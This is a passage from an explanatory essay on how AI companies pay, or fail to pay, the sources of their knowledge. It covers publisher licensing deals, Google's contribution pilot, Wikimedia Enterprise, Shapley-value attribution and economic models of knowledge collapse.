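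About 73 million people a day were using Reddit at the time, so dividing the $203 million equally would have given each of them less than $3. That is a reasonable argument against paying every user, but a weaker one for paying nobody, because a small minority of users write most of the useful posts and moderators often work unpaid for years.

According to *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Stack Overflow used to earn most of its money from advertising but has turned to repackaging its data for AI training. Programmers wrote the answers on Stack Overflow to help each other, and the company now sells them to the makers of the products that replaced the site.

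Academic publishers have made similar deals. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would pay it an initial $10 million for access to its content. Many of its authors first heard about the deal from the press. The publisher said it would pay royalties where authors' contracts provided for them, which helps some book authors. Journals don't normally pay royalties on articles, so the researchers in Hedoin's account and their universities get nothing from this sale either.

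### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit over piracy. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees. For most trade books, the author and the publisher split the payment equally unless they agree otherwise.

Before the settlement, the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was buying printed copies and scanning them. He objected to Anthropic downloading more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries and keeping them. The settlement pays for that past conduct, not for training. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and gives it no license for future training. An author whose book Anthropic bought secondhand and scanned gets nothing for that copy, because authors earn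 no royalty on used books.

Most of the seven million copies didn't qualify for the settlement. Many were duplicates, and it includes only books whose owners had registered the copyright in the United States in time. Foreign or self-published authors who never registered get nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded their book.

In late 2024, HarperCollins invited some nonfiction authors to let an AI company train on their books for three years. The fee was $5,000 per book, and the author would get half. That $2,500 is more than the $1,500 an author gets from splitting a $3,000 piracy settlement payment equally with a publisher. The comparison is rough because HarperCollins picked the books it offered, whereas the settlement pays the same for obscure books that AI companies might not have wanted to license.

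Anthropic could also have lost far more at trial, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. The $3,000 therefore reflects both sides' guesses about what a jury would do. It is a poor measure of what a book contributes to a model, and it does not help people who wrote for the open web, because no pirate library was involved there.

### Google's contribution pilot

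In October 2024 Google began showing advertisements with AI Overviews to all users of its American mobile app. Someone who asked how to get a grass stain out of jeans might see instructions followed by advertisements for laundry products. A spokesperson said at the time that Google would not share the revenue with the publishers whose pages the summaries cited, according to Fortune (2024).

Google has started paying some digital publishers for contributing to its AI answers. *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, an article on the technology news site The Information, describes a test that Google calls the AI contribution pilot. Site owners join through Search Console, Google's free dashboard for website owners, and can leave at any time. They earn money when a page "significantly" contributes to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app.

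Google pays only for pages that influence an answer while the model is generating it, according to the Google help page reproduced in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). A page that Google uses afterwards to confirm a fact, or links to once the answer is finished, earns nothing. A site can therefore appear as a link in an AI Overview without being paid for it, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*.

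The payments vary widely. The Information's sources said one publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year, and another had collected $50,000 to $60,000 within a few months. Some smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue.

Some accounts give 0.1% of advertising revenue as the average payment across the whole pilot. Rijo shows that this can't be right for the top earner, which would need $1 billion in advertising revenue to match that figure. The original report also said the payments were a larger share of that publisher's income. Sites on niche subjects with devoted readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Several larger publishers have stayed out in the hope of a better offer.

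Google told the trade publication Digiday that the pilot is an early test of how best to reward good content, on top of the traffic and tools it already provides. Erickson makes a similar case for the company in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, writing that Google sends websites billions of clicks a day and listing payment for grounding as one of several partnerships it is trying out.

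Critics quoted in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) called Google's pilot a "legal fig leaf", presumably because Google could point to it in court or to regulators. Participating publishers see a monthly total but no breakdown, and the total rises and falls without explanation. One participating executive told The Information that Google seemed to be testing a deal in which it uses the content and decides for itself what the content is worth.

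The critics' complaint about secrecy is stronger than their complaint about the amounts. Payments may be low in an early test and improve later, but a publisher can't judge whether they have improved without knowing what Google is paying for. Google has a reason to keep the formula secret, because site owners would write pages to suit it, as they have done with search rankings for 25 years. It could still tell each publisher which pages earned money and for how many answers.

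### Google's deals with news publishers

Google runs a separate program for news, the News AI pilot. It had more than 200 publications in June 2026 and more than 400 by October, when CNN, Axios and the Financial Times joined. BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026) reports that Google will pay them for "enhanced content rights", which it can use to develop new AI features with links to the sources. Neither side disclosed the sums. Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026) presents the expansion as a response to people's changing information habits.

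The rights may go further than the announcement suggests. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that relied on an unnamed source. According to that source, Google asks publishers in the program for broad rights that could include training its models on their articles. Publishers that refuse to join will eventually lose their annual fee for appearing in Google News, because Google plans to end the older program that pays it. Google replied that it was expanding its partnerships as people's news preferences change, but the reply, as PYMNTS quotes it, didn't address training.

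The older program appears to be Google News Showcase, which has more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries. The British trade publication Press Gazette says that Showcase has distributed at least $1 billion since 2020, and that many in the industry see it as a way to buy goodwill. If they are right, publishers never had much claim to the fee. But many have probably budgeted for it, and a publisher now risks losing money if it keeps its training rights, even though Google's own settings let any website refuse training for free.

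The new deal could still be good for some publishers. Without knowing the old fee, the new fee and the exact rights, outsiders can't tell whether Google is paying extra for training or getting it for roughly what it used to spend on goodwill.

### Wikipedia and other free sources

The Wikimedia Foundation sells convenient access to Wikipedia through a paid service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Customers get a live feed of edits, daily copies of the whole site, tables and references in a form that software can read, and staff to call when something breaks. The Foundation can't sell permission to use Wikipedia, because the license already gives that to everyone. A company could also collect the same text with its own crawlers, so the Foundation can't charge much more than that would cost.

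In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity and the French AI company Mistral were customers. Google had signed up in 2022. The announcement didn't give the terms, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the list, though the Foundation lets customers stay anonymous.

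Wikimedia Enterprise had revenue of $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, according to its latest annual report. This was up from $3.4 million the year before and made up 4.0% of the Wikimedia Foundation's total revenue. The service had 13 customers on its paid tier, including some that were on trial or paying in kind. Its profit of $3.9 million covered the losses of its first years. Amazon and Meta were customers before the January announcement, so the $8.3 million may include some of their payments.

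The Foundation limits Enterprise to 30% of its revenue so that it keeps relying mainly on small donors. On total revenue of about $208 million, the limit would be about $62 million, so the service could grow more than sevenfold before reaching it. The contracts also move some of the heaviest users off Wikipedia's public servers, and the revenue figure doesn't include that saving.

Volunteers get none of this money directly. Many wouldn't want it, since they write for pleasure or because they believe in free knowledge, and other editors distrust people who edit for pay. The Signpost's essay instead proposes that the Foundation spend 25% of its revenue on supporting its community and help contributors earn a decent living from the work. That share would be about $52 million a year, six times what Enterprise brings in, so AI companies would have to pay far more to fund it.

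Governments mostly give their text away too. The US federal government has no copyright in what its employees write for it, and Britain publishes most official web pages under a license that permits commercial use with attribution. The civil servant who wrote the page on deposit schemes receives no payment when an AI answer uses it. This hardly seems unjust, since taxpayers have already paid for the page, it carries no advertisements, and its purpose is to tell tenants the rules.

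### What is one page worth?

A company that wanted to pay every source fairly would have to work out how much each one contributed. This is difficult even when the company knows which pages it fetched.

If an AI company pays for each page by its marginal value, meaning how much worse the answer would be without that page, it may pay nothing for information that appears on several sites. Suppose three websites each state that a tenant has three months to start a deposit dispute, and an assistant reads all three before answering. If any one page disappeared, the other two would still supply the deadline, so each has a marginal value of zero. The company would owe the websites nothing, although their pages together supplied the whole answer.

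In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different method for dividing the gains from any joint effort. Sources are added one at a time, and each is credited with the value it adds, averaged over every possible order. Three sites, A, B and C, can be added in six orders.

| Order | Value A adds | Value B adds | Value C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
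| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/3** |

Each site gets a third, and the shares add up to the full value. The general formula for a source *i* among *n* sources is

*φ*<sub>*i*</sub> = sum over *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*S* stands for each possible group of the other sources, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of sources in it. The function *v* gives the value of the answer that a group can support. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group arrives before *i*. With three identical sites, only the empty group leaves anything for the next site to add, so the sum is 0! × 2! ÷ 3!, or one third.

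This divides the credit among the sources, but the AI company contributes too. We can count it as a fourth participant and assume that an answer needs the company and at least one site. The company then adds the value whenever it isn't the first to arrive, which is in three quarters of the orders. A site adds the value only if it arrives second, right after the company, which happens in one order out of twelve. The company gets 3/4 of the credit and each of the three sites gets 1/12.

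Under this method, the company and a single site would each get half. With 99 interchangeable sites, the company would get 99% and the sites would share the remaining 1%. The writers of a widely published fact would therefore earn almost nothing, even if all of them were careful and correct. That might be why niche sites do relatively well in Google's pilot, although nobody outside Google knows whether its formula works similarly.

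Shapley's method also rewards copying. If a spammer puts seven copies of the deadline online beside the three original pages, the spammer collects 70% of the sources' share. A fair scheme would have to identify who wrote a fact first or who checked it. For a legal deadline, a government department wrote it first.

The calculations also take a lot of computing. The exact method requires generating an answer and judging its value for every possible group of pages. Ten pages form 1,024 groups, and thirty form more than a billion. Engineers can instead estimate the shares from a sample of the possible orders, which is practical for grounding if the money at stake justifies the computing. Estimating shares for training is much harder because a model learns from millions of documents, and nobody can retrain it for every group of them.

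Google's rule about pages that shape the answer during generation avoids most of this arithmetic. But if three pages say the same thing, the company must still pay one, pay all of them, or decide that none contributed significantly.

Google tried to measure the value of European news as a whole by hiding it from the search results of 1% of its users in eight EU countries. It did this during negotiations over what it owed publishers under European copyright law. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025) reports that use of Google fell by 0.8% and that advertising revenue didn't measurably change. The consulting firm Coalfire later confirmed that Google had set up the test and calculated the results correctly.

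Removing all the publishers at once was a better test than removing them one by one, because no newspaper could replace another. But other pages that mentioned the same events may have filled some of the gap. The test also measured the value of news to Google's advertising business, and advertisers have little to sell to someone reading about an election. News could therefore add almost nothing to that business and still be worth a great deal to readers. Still, the result shows that European publishers can't expect much from a formula based on the advertising their articles bring in.

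The same logic weakens the bargaining position of the larger publishers holding out for better terms from the contribution pilot. If one withdraws a page that has close substitutes, the AI's answer hardly changes. Refusing would matter if a publisher had something nobody else did, or if enough publishers refused at once.

### Payments and losses

A hypothetical website earns $5 million a year from advertising, and Google pays it 0.1% of that, or $5,000, through the pilot. If AI answers reduce its visits by 10% and advertising income falls in proportion, the site loses about $500,000, a hundred times the payment.

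A 10% loss is plausible for a site that depends on Google. By Agarwal and Sen's figures, AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside websites by about 16% across all searches, so a site that gets 60% of its visits from Google would lose nearly 10% of its total. The 0.1% is close to the most that several small and midsize sites in the pilot are getting. A $1 million payment would offset the same loss for a publisher with $10 million in advertising income, so the pilot may be a good deal for a few publishers.

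As with Tailwind, some of the lost income may never reach an AI company. Even if Google paid the site everything it gained from the site's pages, the site could still be worse off, and a payment that covered the whole loss might be more than the pages earn for Google.

The payments are hard to compare with the AI companies' revenue. OpenAI publishes only selected figures, and Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, describes the 2025 results that leaked to the press as pretty rough. Press reports put its revenue that year at about $13 billion. Google doesn't report income from AI answers separately from its search advertising revenue, which was more than $220 billion in 2025.

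| Payment | Amount | Payer's revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI to News Corp** | about $50 million a year, including credits | about $13 billion in 2025 | about 0.4% |
| **Google's contribution pilot, if all 100 publishers earned $1 million** | $100 million a year | more than $220 billion from search advertising | under 0.05% |
| **Anthropic's settlement with authors** | $1.5 billion, once | about $5 billion a year at the time | about 30% of one year |

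The figure in the Google row is a deliberately high guess, since most participants earn far less than $1 million. OpenAI has deals with many publishers besides News Corp, so its total payments exceed 0.4% of its revenue. Wikimedia Enterprise's customers together paid it $8.3 million in a year, about as much as Google earns from search advertising in 20 minutes.

Small percentages don't prove that anyone is underpaying. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so in a sense its investors are paying for the licenses. Google is very profitable and can't use that defense, but it can reply that most of its search revenue comes from people who are shopping, not from questions that a dictionary or an encyclopedia would answer.

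Spotify pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the owners of recordings and songs. A listener who wants a particular song won't accept a different one, and Spotify can't legally play it without the owner's permission. The tenant in Manchester doesn't mind which website the three-month deadline came from, and courts haven't settled whether an AI company needs permission to repeat it.

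## Will people keep producing public knowledge?

AI companies pay publishers for text that people have already written. Assistants will also need text that nobody has written yet, and economists have long doubted that markets supply enough of it. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the classic reasons. Finding something out can cost a great deal, but passing it on costs almost nothing, so once somebody knows a fact, everyone should have it for free. Whoever found it then earns nothing from the people who use it. A patent or a paywall brings in some income, but only by excluding people who could have used the knowledge at no extra cost.

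Arrow thought the shortage would be worst in basic research, whose main users are other researchers. He concluded that governments and other nonprofit bodies have to pay for much of it, and noted that universities and private individuals had always done a lot of it, partly for reasons other than money. He also noticed that some information is a by-product, as when a shopkeeper learns what customers want by running the shop. Much of the public web started in a similar way, with programmers posting fixes they had already made for their own bugs.

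### Which motives need readers

When people read an AI assistant's answer instead of the original page, some motives for writing weaken more than others. Advertising income suffers most because it falls as visits fall. Salaried civil servants and professors get paid however many people read their pages. Writers can build a reputation without visits, but only if readers know their names, which answers drawn from the assistant's training often leave out.

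People who do research out of curiosity hardly need readers. Someone who enjoys working out the history of a branch railway has had most of the fun before publishing anything, and can just as well leave the results in a notebook. People who share knowledge out of generosity need someone to help. They answered questions on Stack Overflow because strangers asked them, and once the strangers took their questions to ChatGPT, even willing experts had few left to answer.

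Some publishers will write for AI assistants instead. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models websites that adjust their pages to win citations in AI answers. It finds that under some common ways of choosing sources, the sites may never stop rewriting their pages.

### The knowledge-collapse model

The best-known model of how AI could dry up public knowledge treats that knowledge as a by-product. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, an MIT working paper, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that good decisions take two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, *θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, is the same for everyone in period *t*, such as how adjudicators treat worn carpets. Context-specific knowledge, *θ*<sub>*i,t*</sub>, concerns only person *i*, such as the state of one tenant's kitchen. The two are complements,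 so knowing the state of the kitchen doesn't help a tenant who doesn't know that the landlord has to justify the deduction.

In each period, the following happens.

1. Each person chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into learning. The effort costs *e*<sup>*α*</sup>/*α*, where *α* is above 1, so each extra bit costs more than the last.
2. The effort produces a private signal about the person's own case, with precision *λ*<sub>I</sub>*e*. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a higher number means less error. The same effort produces a faint public signal about general knowledge, with precision *λ*<sub>G</sub>*e*.
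3. An AI agent gives each person a recommendation about their own case, with precision *τ*<sub>A</sub>. It adds nothing to general knowledge.
4. The community, of size *I*, pools the public signals. They add *λ*<sub>G</sub>*Ie* to the stock of general knowledge, *X*.
5. The world changes by a random amount with variance Σ², so part of the stock goes out of date before the next period's people inherit it.

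The stock therefore evolves as

*X*<sub>next</sub> = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (*X* + *λ*<sub>G</sub>*Ie*)]

People ignore what their effort does for the stock, because one person's share is too small to notice. They learn only to handle their own case, and the reward for a little more effort is proportional to

*G*(*X*) × *g*(*σ*<sup>−2</sup> + *λ*<sub>I</sub>*e* + *τ*<sub>A</sub>)

*G*(*X*) is the probability of getting the general part right, which rises with the stock. The sum in the second bracket is everything the person knows about their own case, including what they knew beforehand (*σ*<sup>−2</sup>), what they learned and what the AI provided. *g* is the benefit of knowing slightly more, which shrinks as the sum grows. Effort therefore rises with the stock and falls as the AI becomes more accurate.

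Whether a small stock of public knowledge can recover depends on how sharply people cut back their effort when the reward for learning falls. The elasticity *ε* = 1/(*α* − 1) is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, and the critical value is 4. When a small stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it drops to about 25% of its previous level. If *ε* is 3, the effort people choose drops only to about 35%, so the stock can recover. If *ε* is 5, their effort drops to about 18%, and the stock keeps shrinking.

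When *ε* is below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same healthy steady state, a stock that reproduces itself from one period to the next. More accurate AI makes that stock smaller. When *ε* is above 4, a stock of zero is also stable. If the AI isn't too accurate, the healthy steady state still exists, with a tipping point between the two. Beyond a critical accuracy, *τ*<sub>A</sub><sup>c</sup>, the healthy steady state disappears and the stock falls to zero wherever it started. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse, in which the AI's advice is as accurate as before but nobody has enough general knowledge to use it.

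To illustrate the tipping point with invented values, suppose *ε* is 10, Σ² is 0.25, and the healthy stock is 2.93. At that stock, people get the general part right 91% of the time. Then an AI agent arrives that is so accurate that people stop learning. It may stay, or a regulator may switch it off after three or four periods.

| Period | Stock if the AI stays | Stock if it goes after three periods | Stock if it goes after four periods |
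|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| **3** | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **4** | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| **5** | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| **10** | 0.35 | 1.57 | 0.61 |
| **13** | 0.28 | 2.50 | 0.51 |

Without AI, the tipping point is about 0.82. A community that removes the AI after three periods is still above that point, but needs ten more periods to regain most of what it lost. If it waits one more period, it never recovers.

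The example is dramatic because *ε* is set at 10. With an *ε* of 5 and the same healthy stock, people could stop learning for more than 1,000 periods and still recover once the AI was gone. So a trap can exist in theory but be very hard to get stuck in.

### Why the best AI might be a mediocre one

Acemoglu and colleagues find that welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. Early improvements help a lot because people know little about their own cases, but later ones add less. Meanwhile, the stock of public knowledge shrinks, and each further loss does more harm.

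If *ε* stays at 5 and the community is ten times as large, people without AI get both parts right 65% of the time in the long run. An AI half as informative as what they already know about their own case (a *τ*<sub>A</sub> of 0.5) raises this to 71%. At 0.8 it falls to 67%, because the stock of knowledge has more than halved. At 1.0 the healthy steady state no longer exists, and the long-run figure is zero.

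Better pooling has no such drawback. If more people share what they learn, the same effort adds more to the stock of knowledge, which makes effort more rewarding. The community in this example can tolerate a *τ*<sub>A</sub> of up to about 0.99, while a community one-tenth its size collapses at about 0.42. This tolerance grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the community's size.

In the policy they derive from this, a regulator first halts AI recommendations completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock can rise above the tipping point. The regulator then allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the best level, adding random error to the recommendations if necessary. The halt fails if the stock has already fallen below the tipping point that applies without AI, as in the table's last column.

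They judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so a halt of any finite length doesn't affect the result, even though patients would get worse advice during it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no developer wants to degrade its own product, and that a cap would need international agreement on accuracy, which is hard to define. They think limits might work within professions that already control how people give advice, but they have more hope for better pooling.

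### Are people like this?

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out people who have spent decades building judgment and now mainly pass it on. She borrows from anthropologists who explain long human lives partly by the help grandmothers give to younger relatives. A senior engineer who trains apprentices isn't working for the reward that AI removes, so AI doesn't discourage that work.

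Even a few such people would change the model's long-run outcome. In the table's example, a healthy community adds about 8 units of precision to the stock each period. If some experts kept adding 0.1 units per period after everyone else stopped, the stock would settle at about 0.58, and people would still get the general part right 56% of the time.

But experts start out as novices, and if AI does the work that novices learn from, there will be fewer experts in thirty years. The evidence from Stack Overflow is also discouraging for Robbins, since experienced members cut back on posting about as much as newcomers did after ChatGPT appeared.

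Acemoglu and colleagues get the same effect in an extension where AI produces general knowledge itself. They add a fixed inflow of "synthetic data", which AI generates without human effort, and have in mind fields where a machine can check the answer, such as games, algorithms and formal proofs. The stock of general knowledge can then no longer settle at zero, although more accurate advice still lowers both effort and the stock. Since AI began proving famous conjectures, this extension has described mathematics better than the main model does. The main model still seems to fit worn carpets better, because no machine can check how an adjudicator will judge one.

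Kallel and El Louadi add that AI can make each unit of human effort more useful to the public. A doctor might use it to turn a difficult case into a published report, or a programmer to turn a quick fix into documentation. This would raise *λ*<sub>G</sub>, which Acemoglu and colleagues hold fixed.

The main model also leaves out any role for AI in spreading general knowledge, on the assumption that the internet already does this well. People who praise AI for widening access would reject that, because they value how it explains general rules in plain words and other languages. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also test a version in which AI improves pooling as it becomes more accurate. Pooling would have to improve very fast to change their conclusion. If *ε* is 5, the stock still dwindles as long as the effective size of the community grows less than about twelvefold for each extra unit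 of *τ*<sub>A</sub>.

The result depends on *ε*, which they don't estimate because they describe their analysis as purely theoretical. An *ε* above 4 means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than a third. That is a very strong response, since estimates of how hours of work respond to pay are usually below 1. But the threshold is lower if people cut the public part of their effort first, as when a programmer in a hurry fixes a bug but skips the write-up. In another extension, where public contributions fall with the square of effort, the threshold is 2 instead of 4.

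Kallel and El Louadi expect *ε* to vary a lot between fields. Licensing and liability push doctors and lawyers to keep learning, but hobbyists have neither. The two suggest measuring the response by comparing public contributions from teams or firms that get AI assistants at different times. But people may be reasoning as much as before in private chats, where researchers can't count it. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow could mean that people are reasoning less or that they have moved to private chats. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which issued the working paper, calls the evidence from such sites "suggestive".

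### When bad answers send people back to learning

The downward spiral depends on people learning less as general knowledge gets worse. They might instead learn more, because a bad assistant is less worth asking. Le (2026) models this reaction in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, using Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from the study of cultural evolution. In Le's model, people can either find out a fact for themselves or ask an AI trained on what everyone wrote earlier. Asking takes less effort, so it spreads. Fewer people then write down anything new, and the AI makes more mistakes, until finding out facts for themselves is worth the effort again.

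In Le's model, if looking something up takes effort worth 30% of the value of a correct answer, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%. Knowledge doesn't collapse, but after a temporary gain, people end up no better off than they were without AI. When looking things up is harder for some people than for others, those who find it hardest keep a lasting benefit. Making answers easy to check helps even more. If checking an answer against a source takes effort worth 5% of a correct answer's value, and people look up the answer themselves when the AI is wrong, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93 and stays there. Le derived these results mathematically and simulated them, but hasn't tested them on real users.

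Both reactions probably occur. A programmer whose code fails knows at once that the answer was bad and looks for a better one, but a tenant who has never heard of deposit schemes can't tell when an answer omits them.

### The originality penalty

One response to Arrow's problem is to give writers a firm legal right to their work and let them sell it to AI companies. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues argue in *Market Design for AI* (2026) that this would still leave too little good writing, and that the shortfall would be greatest among the most original writers.

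The model has one AI firm and many creators. The firm first offers each creator a price per unit of effort. Each creator then chooses an effort, *h*, which costs the creator *ch*²/2. A piece of work is an estimate of the best answer to a user's question, and it contains two kinds of error. The creator's own error shrinks with effort. The other is shared among creators, such as a fashion or a prejudice, though some pick it up much more than others.

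If a creator is free of the common error, each unit of their effort adds one unit of precision to the AI. Suppose each unit of precision is worth $1 and *c* is 1, so that at effort *h* the next unit of effort costs the creator *h* dollars. Society would want the creator to continue until that cost reaches $1, when *h* is 1. But to get an effort of *h*, the firm has to pay *h* dollars for every unit, or *h*² in total. Its profit is *h* − *h*², which is highest when *h* is one half. The firm buys half the ideal amount because buying more would raise the price of every unit.

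Creators whose work is similar lose less. The tenth report of the same event adds little, so even the ideal amount of effort is small, and a firm that halved it would lose more in information than it saved. In a market crowded with such creators, each makes about 79% of the ideal effort. Dai and colleagues call the difference the originality penalty. The penalty is how far original creators fall short of what would be best for everyone, so they may still earn more than imitators, just as Shapley's method gives more to the only site with a fact than to one of 99 interchangeable sites.

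The figure of exactly half assumes a single buyer. In practice, several AI companies compete, and a publisher can license the same article to all of them, so the real shortfall may be smaller. The model also assumes that creators care only about money and produce nothing when the price is zero, which is untrue of Wikipedia's editors.

Dai and colleagues also extend the model to cover changes over time. As the AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more, so their work becomes more alike and less valuable to the firm. If the firm pays everyone the same price, that price stays low and original creators may leave. The AI's quality then reaches a limit, however much ordinary text the firm buys. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". In the model, original creators would stay if the firm could identify them and pay them more.

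### Why models improved while their sources shrank

Several theories predict that AI will get worse if people stop contributing. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) assumes that AI gets worse as more people use it, because it trains on its own output. With the settings from one of its examples, two partners who do a job themselves each gain 2.5 after their effort is subtracted. The first person to use AI gains 3.0, so others follow, and quality falls until half the population uses it. Everyone then gains 2.25, less than before AI existed.

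So far, AI models have improved even as Stack Overflow has nearly emptied and Wikipedia has lost readers. Since 2022, they have gone from failing at simple arithmetic to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Kallel and El Louadi regard worsening AI advice as the knowledge-collapse theory's most distinctive prediction, and say the theory would be in trouble if the advice held up for long enough. Their test is stricter than the original equations, in which the quality of AI advice, *τ*<sub>A</sub>, is constant and only people's general knowledge declines. Better models are still a problem for the wider worry about public knowledge, and there are four plausible explanations for the improvement.

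Private use of AI may have replaced public posts as a source of data, as in Vincent and Pham's account of coding sessions. In the terms of the knowledge-collapse model, people still produce the public signal, but a company collects it. The stock of knowledge keeps growing, but other people benefit from it only through the company's product.

AI companies also pay for new knowledge directly, by hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems, model answers and scoring guides. Mercor, which recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate, they earn more in a week than Wikimedia Enterprise took in during a year. Dai and colleagues point out that tests and scoring guides let a buyer pay for quality, which should protect some original experts from the curse of precision. This is one solution to Arrow's problem, but the public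 can rarely read what the experts write.

Models can also learn from problems whose answers a machine can check. In programming, for example, a company can have a model attempt millions of problems, test the resulting programs automatically, and train the model on the ones that pass. This kind of training probably explains much of the progress in mathematics and programming. It also makes Stack Overflow a poor test of the theory, because programming, the field that lost the most public discussion, is one of the easiest in which to replace that discussion as training data.

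The damage may take time to show. Stack Overflow's old answers are still online, and models can still be trained on them. But Le's experiments with a small language model suggest that such an archive can't keep a model up to date when facts change. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in some city, and trained successive versions of the model on text that was 30% new and 70% written by the previous version. When nobody moved, a model that kept its memory from one version to the next gave the correct city for 65% of the people. When 40% of the people moved between versions, it gave the correct city for 28% and a former city for another 21%.

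Delay should therefore show up first where facts change, machines can't check them and no company pays an expert to write them down. English tenancy law is a fairly good example. The government publishes the new rules, but tenants learn how adjudicators apply them partly from other tenants who post the outcomes of their cases. If those tenants tell only their AI assistants, a later tenant may get a fluent answer based on how adjudicators decided cases before the rules changed in May 2026.

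## Proposals for paying sources and for public alternatives

If English tenants stop posting the outcomes of their deposit disputes, somebody could pay a housing charity to collect and publish them. Most proposals for supporting sources would have AI companies provide the money, but differ on what would oblige them to do so. Other proposals would use public money to build datasets and assistants that no company controls.

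| Proposal | Who pays whom | What triggers payment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charging per crawl** | AI company pays website | A crawler fetches a page | The crawler hides its identity, or one copy serves many answers |
| **Opting out of AI summaries** | Nobody, unless a deal follows | Google wants the page back | Google uses somebody else's page |
| **Copyright claims** | AI company pays copyright owner | A court ruling, or the fear of one | The answer repeats only facts |
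| **Compulsory license** | AI companies pay a collecting body, which pays copyright owners | An AI product earns revenue | Nobody can divide the money well |
| **Levy** | AI companies pay a fund for new work | An AI product earns revenue | Whoever runs the fund chooses badly |
| **Public data and models** | Taxpayers or donors pay the builders | A budget decision | The model falls behind, or the budget ends |

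### Blocking crawlers and charging them

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers shouldn't visit, but crawlers can ignore it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers and started a trial of a service called pay per crawl.

1. An AI company's crawler asks for a page.
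2. Cloudflare replies with error code 402, "Payment Required", and the site's price. Engineers reserved this code for online payments in the 1990s, and hardly anyone had used it.
3. If the company accepts the price, its crawler asks again and includes a promise to pay.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the company and passes the money to the site.

The site earns money each time a crawler fetches a page, no matter how many answers the company writes from that copy. A news page that changes every hour could therefore earn money repeatedly, while a page on the height of Mount Fuji might earn it only once. For training, the company needs only one copy of either page. The system also depends on recognizing crawlers, and Britannica alleges that Perplexity got around its instructions to stay away.

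A site can charge more if AI companies need its pages, but most sites don't have that advantage. Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without text from websites that had told AI crawlers to stay out. Leaving this text out had almost no effect on the models' general knowledge, but models trained without major publishers' text did worse in specialized fields such as biomedicine.

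Blocking also affects people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that in one year, from 2023 to 2024, sites closed off more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sources in one widely used training collection. Academic and nonprofit crawlers often face the same restrictions. In August 2025 Reddit blocked the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) lists the closing of the open web among five questions that need urgent attention.

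### Leaving AI summaries but staying in search

Sites can't use pay per crawl on Google without losing the visitors Google search sends them, because Google uses the same crawler for search and AI Overviews. Google has long offered a separate setting, Google-Extended, but it covers products outside search, such as the Gemini app.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in changing this. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on June 3, requires Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI features and bars Google from lowering their ordinary search ranking if they do. The CMA counts anyone who puts material on the web as a publisher, so the rules cover a housing charity as well as a newspaper. Most of the rules took effect in early December, and a control for individual pages is due in March 2027.

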